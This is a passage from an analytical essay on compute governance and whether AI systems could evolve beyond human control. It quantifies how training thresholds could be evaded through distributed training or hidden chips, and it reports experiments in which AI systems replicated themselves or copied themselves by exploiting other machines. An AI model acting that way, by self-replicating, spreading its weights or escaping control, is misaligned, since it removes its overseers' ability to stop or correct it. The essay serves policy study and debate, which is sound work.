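3. They are quantifiable, since people can measure, report and verify an amount of computing power.
4. Few firms make them. A small number of companies dominate chip design, fabrication, and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

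Governments could use these properties to monitor AI development, for example by requiring cloud companies to report large training runs or by keeping an international register of chips. They could also use these properties to enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues explore a proposal to physically limit the connections between chips. Thousands of chips training one model have to average their results after every batch, so slow connections would greatly slow a large training run but barely affect a chip that serves a small model by itself. Another proposal is multiparty control, under which a risky training run could start only if several parties agreed.

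The paper warns that its argument is limited by better algorithms, evasion, and narrow models that are dangerous despite needing little compute. It also recommends leaving small-scale AI computing unregulated, partly to protect privacy. That would intentionally exempt the law firm's fine-tune and a copy of the example model on somebody's desktop.

Later critics object that regulators measure the wrong computation. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes current compute governance as "a governance of training". A model can also do better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts at a problem, and the compute for this can rival a small training run. (The example model would need to make ten million attempts of 10,000 tokens each to match the compute used to train a 1-billion-parameter test model in the earlier example.) *Beyond Training* cites Hooker, who calls compute thresholds shortsighted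 for ignoring such methods, and Pistillo and Villalobos, who list four ways a developer could get round a training threshold. It describes an emerging view that thresholds are still useful for a first screening but that regulators also need rules for inference.

This is a good objection to treating training compute as a measure of ability. It is a weaker objection to controlling chips, because heavy inference needs chips too. An operator that needs ten million attempts per problem would need far more computing power than a desktop provides.

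### How far the argument reaches

The four properties fit frontier training runs best. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train. At the 1.1 kilowatts per H100 used earlier, that is 11 to 110 megawatts. The data centre's owner can hardly overlook such a run, and can refuse it or stop it partway through.

Smaller successors are harder to spot. The example model's 2,100 chips would take up a small part of a large data centre, where the owner would see them but an outsider probably wouldn't. The distilled network from the earlier example, also a successor, took 124,000 H100-hours, or 57 chips for 90 days. Control of compute therefore holds back large training runs, whatever they produce, but many successors can be made without one.

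The number of chips limits the total number of running copies, and nobody can secretly operate 1.9 gigawatts of chips, the amount OpenAI operated openly at the end of 2025. But a limit on chips doesn't determine which model's copies run on them. In the earlier example of models A and B, model B lost a third of its copies although the number of chips stayed the same.

Keeping a closed model's weights secret provides much of the protection against copying that people might attribute to control of chips. Anthropic could shut down Fable 5 within hours in June 2026, even though many chips around the world could have run it, because outsiders didn't have the file. Open weights remove this protection. Sastry and colleagues use "AI chips" to mean high-end data-centre chips, but a desktop graphics card with 24 GB of memory can hold the 15 GB version of the example model.

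The argument fails for fine-tuning. The law firm's fine-tune used less than one 500,000th of the compute at the European threshold for systemic risk, and less than one five-millionth of that at California's. Lowering the thresholds wouldn't help. The GB200 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could do over nine million jobs of that size every day, and an inspector couldn't tell which of them were fine-tunes by counting operations, because running copies use similar amounts. Merging two variants takes so little arithmetic that any laptop with room for the files could do it.

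For fine-tuned variants, access to the weights matters much more than control of compute. The developer makes its one effective decision about all future variants when it decides whether to release the weights.

### How long a training threshold would last

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments could still restrain AI later if they decided they had to. Barnett considers a strict international agreement under which states would ban training above a compute threshold, move all large clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that undermines the threshold. People could keep using existing models. Even such an agreement could fail in several ways.

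One is that training gets more efficient. The estimates that Barnett cites for how fast the compute needed for a given level of ability falls range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At a steady rate of r per year, a training run becomes k times cheaper after

years = ln(k) / ln(r)

k has to be 360,000 for the example model to cost no more than today's fine-tune, but only about 2,100 for one H100 to train the model in 90 days.

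| Yearly fall in compute needed | One H100 could train it in 90 days after | It would cost as much as today's fine-tune after |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7 years | 12 years |
| 6-fold | 4 years | 7 years |
| 60-fold | 2 years | 3 years |

The last row assumes that the highest estimate holds for years, so it is not a forecast. And a person who trained the example model's equal on one chip in 2033 would have a 2026 model, which the large models of 2033 would presumably outperform. Having more chips remains an advantage as training becomes more efficient, but control of compute gradually becomes less effective at restricting any fixed level of ability. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, California's threshold, would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years, less than the example model took. If the danger begins at a particular level of ability, regulators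 have to keep lowering the threshold, and Barnett concludes that the approach would probably fail altogether once a single consumer chip was enough to train such a model.

This is why the imagined agreement restricts research as well as training. Controlling chips also lets governments limit research to some extent, because developers spend most of their research compute on experiments. But many useful experiments are small, and a ban on research is far harder to verify than a ban on data centres. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, which would help much less if AI systems did the research.

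### Training across many sites

A developer could also evade the threshold by splitting one large run among clusters too small for anyone to monitor, but the run would be much slower. Suppose the example model's developer spreads its 2,100 chips over about 130 sites with 16 chips each. At each training step, the sites have to average their changes to 30 billion weights, which take up 60 GB at two bytes each. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, a site needs eight minutes to send its changes and another eight to receive the average. Chips in one data centre average their changes every two seconds. At 16 minutes for each of its 3.6 million steps, the scattered run would take about 110 years.

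Distributed training methods get round this by letting each site work alone for many steps between exchanges. If the sites shared their changes every 500 steps, the run would take about 170 days instead of 90, assuming the model learned equally well. Frontier companies and smaller groups are publishing research on whether it would.

Barnett proposes countermeasures such as having governments limit the memory of unmonitored clusters and having internet providers look for the traffic. By the GPT-3 ratio used earlier, training the example model needs at least 206 GB, so a 200 GB limit would rule out this simple scheme, but it would also apply to anyone with three H100s. Each site in the example would upload about 2.5 TB a day for nearly six months, which would be conspicuous unless the developer disguised it. Spreading the training out therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, to detect,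 and much slower on ordinary connections.

### Chips already sold

A government can block sales of new chips, but it has to find existing chips before it can control them. Barnett considers new production considerably easier to track because few factories make high-end chips. Smuggled chips may have left no sales records, and states might stockpile chips before a ban or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

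Even a small share of chips that escaped control could be enough to train a model the size of the example. Its pre-training would need about 12 racks of GB200s for 90 days, and Nvidia had sold about 27,000 racks by the end of 2025. If inspectors found 99.9% of them, the missing 27 could train two such models at once. Going by Epoch AI's estimate, a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 900 racks for 90 days, or 3.3% of the total. Hiding that many would be harder, especially as most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

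Control of compute restricts training most at the frontier and less below it. The three threats also make each other worse. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a secret run needs, and distributed training lets its operator use scattered chips.

### Small clusters and dangerous models

Barnett argues that restraining training is much easier than restraining inference, because a few chips can run a model that took thousands to train. The weights of the largest open models are about 1 TB, which would fit in the memory of six GB200s. To stop people running a trained model that they considered too dangerous to use, governments would have to find and monitor clusters of that size, or verify that chips ran only approved models. If the weights were public and the model fitted on an unmonitored cluster, it might be impossible to stop everyone from running it.

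Ordering the developer to delete the model wouldn't be enough either, because training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in many checkpoints, and nobody has found a reliable way to prove that no copy survives. Barnett rates the release of such a model as almost impossible to reverse, while governments could recover from someone tampering with chip monitors.

The paper's definition of a "catastrophically dangerous" model includes models that are harmless as they stand but that somebody could modify to cause a catastrophe. The definition is this broad because fine-tuning takes little compute. If nobody can stop people from making fine-tuned variants, the last good opportunity to prevent them is before a developer trains or releases the parent model.

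The reasoning is sound, but regulators would find it hard to act on. Barnett concedes that nobody knows a model's abilities before training and recommends acting early for that reason. A threshold low enough to rule out every model that would have a dangerous variant would also rule out many whose variants would only have done harmless work, such as drafting contracts.

### Domestication and its critics

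Biologists and philosophers have had much the same argument about AI evolution, centered on control of reproduction. Boudry and Friederich borrow their criterion from animal domestication. A population is domesticated if people decide which animals breed, and feral if the animals regain that choice. House cats are at best partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates.

The criterion matters because breeding can reward the opposite of selfishness. An aggressive dog may do well in the wild, but many breeders destroyed such dogs or kept them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich therefore reject Hendrycks's inference that AI systems will become selfish because they undergo selection. They don't claim that domesticated AI is safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could select AI systems for lethality. They also accept that AI systems could be gravely dangerous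 if they reproduced without supervision and competed with each other.

Boudry and Friederich's evidence of human control mostly concerns successors. It still holds for large successors, because a company's managers have to allocate the chips. But Boudry and Friederich also write that human designers decide to launch any given digital entity. That is no longer true of running copies, though the error may not harm their argument much, because selection among copies with identical weights can't make the model more selfish.

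### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published an opposing view in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry co-wrote a classic book on the major transitions in evolution. In their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and human control erodes. They argue that current trends could soon produce AI capable of Darwinian evolution. They mainly recommend "absolute and complete" centralized human control of AI reproduction, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

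Boudry agrees about the stakes. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he writes, "Everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction." He disagrees about how close the ecosystem scenario is.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that the comparison with domestication assumes centralized control. In a passage quoted by Boudry in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they write that where weights are open, copying and modification are cheap and many selectors shape fitness, which "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". This claim is about exact copies and fine-tuned variants, and the costs support it, since anyone with $40 can make a variant without approval.

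Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from the decisions, often unconscious, of thousands of people with no central programme. He adds that people's varied tastes make it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one type. If some users select models for offensive hacking, the harm comes from those users' intentions, not from blind evolution.

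The point about varied tastes is doubtful. In the Hugging Face census, thousands of people adapted models separately, yet their changes tended to go in the same directions. Selfishness was not one of those directions, and the census compared labels rather than behaviour. On the larger question, each side is half right, because a breeder scenario requires two conditions and open weights meet only the first. People still choose which variants to make and keep, so the selection isn't blind. But no one can end a lineage, because each holder controls only the copies on their own machines.

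Müller and his co-authors also doubt that breeding AI resembles breeding animals. Farmers selected for milk or wool, which didn't help the animals escape, while developers select for cognitive ability, which might help AI escape. Boudry answers that people have selected chess programs for cognitive ability for decades without making them any harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only output moves, while an agent can run commands, including ones that start more agents.

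Both sides discuss the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which a language model rewrites the code of a coding agent, tests the result and keeps an archive of agents to build on. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think it is moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people wrote the coding tests that largely determine which agents get offspring, so the system seems to be a breeder scenario. As he describes it, the agents inherit code, so we can learn little from it about any of the three ways of multiplying a model's weights.

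### Replies in July

Boudry condensed his essay into a commentary for PNAS, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in July with *Reply to Boudry* (2026). They argue from the precautionary principle that when experts disagree and the possibilities include the collapse of society, governments should plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They add that breeders of complex AI will only be able to judge it by its behaviour, which could hide a rare but catastrophic fault.

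Müller and colleagues argue that the danger is close, citing experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting or copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They acknowledge that this is not yet a result of evolution, but say it opens the way to the ecosystem scenario.

Those experiments concern exact copying, so the copies would also need a way to make variants before selection could change the model. Control of compute does offer some protection here, because LoRA fine-tuning of the example model takes about 60 GB of memory and nine H100-hours. Few hijacked household devices could manage that, though a stolen data-centre account easily could.

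In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry rejects the appeal to precaution because bans can do harm too. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, prolonged the use of deadlier fossil fuels. He concedes that a precautionary principle limited to irreversible catastrophes might be defensible. He also compares judging AI by its behaviour to the work of dog breeders, who judged dogs by their behaviour for millennia without understanding genetics.

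He also argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its propagation doesn't depend on deception. That seems too strong, because people run more copies of a model they overrate, whether or not it wants to survive, as in Harris's account of deception.

The two sides are closer on policy than their rhetoric suggests, since Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. In practice, the demand for complete central control divides them. With a great deal of international cooperation, a government could come close to such control over frontier training runs, but it could not achieve it over variants of weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

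Müller and his co-authors warn that any imperfect control will select for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. This applies to variants and copies that can multiply despite the control. It applies less well to a threshold on training, because a blocked training run produces no successor, and when a run evades the threshold, it is usually because the developer, rather than the AI, has adapted by finding a way around the rule.

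### Measuring whether a system can evolve

A second letter to PNAS that month accepted the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but complained that regulators couldn't apply it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want an assessment of whether the whole system around a model contains a working evolutionary loop. It would cover five properties:

1. whether the system can replicate or start new instances by itself;
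2. whether prompts, memories, adapters, code or other changes persist and pass on;
3. whether it has a source of variation, such as fine-tuning, merging or rewriting its own tools;
4. whether anything selects among the results, from benchmarks and market success to evading removal;
5. what it can reach, such as a web browser, cloud computing or a robot.

This list describes the risk from copies and variants better than any count of FLOP. A system could have all five properties while using less compute in a year than the example model's pre-training used in an hour. The list would also cover inheritance through saved notes, which a training threshold does not. It is much less useful for successors trained from scratch, because regulators can already measure the compute used to train them.

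Despite the title, Rana and Singh don't give numerical thresholds. On its own, the first property describes any agent that can launch a sub-agent, and the fourth describes almost every commercial product. An assessor would need a way to decide how strongly the five properties must work together before a system counts as evolvable.

Their rules for release are more definite. Developers of high-impact agent systems would keep lineage records for adapters, merges, prompts and memories. No system would be allowed to acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and every agent variant would carry a signature that its issuer could revoke. A company that hosts its own model could do all of this now, and cloud providers could refuse to run unsigned agents. With open weights, the rules work only if whoever has the file cooperates. Hugging Face's voluntary records already have many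 gaps, and a revoked signature won't stop someone from loading a model on their own machine.
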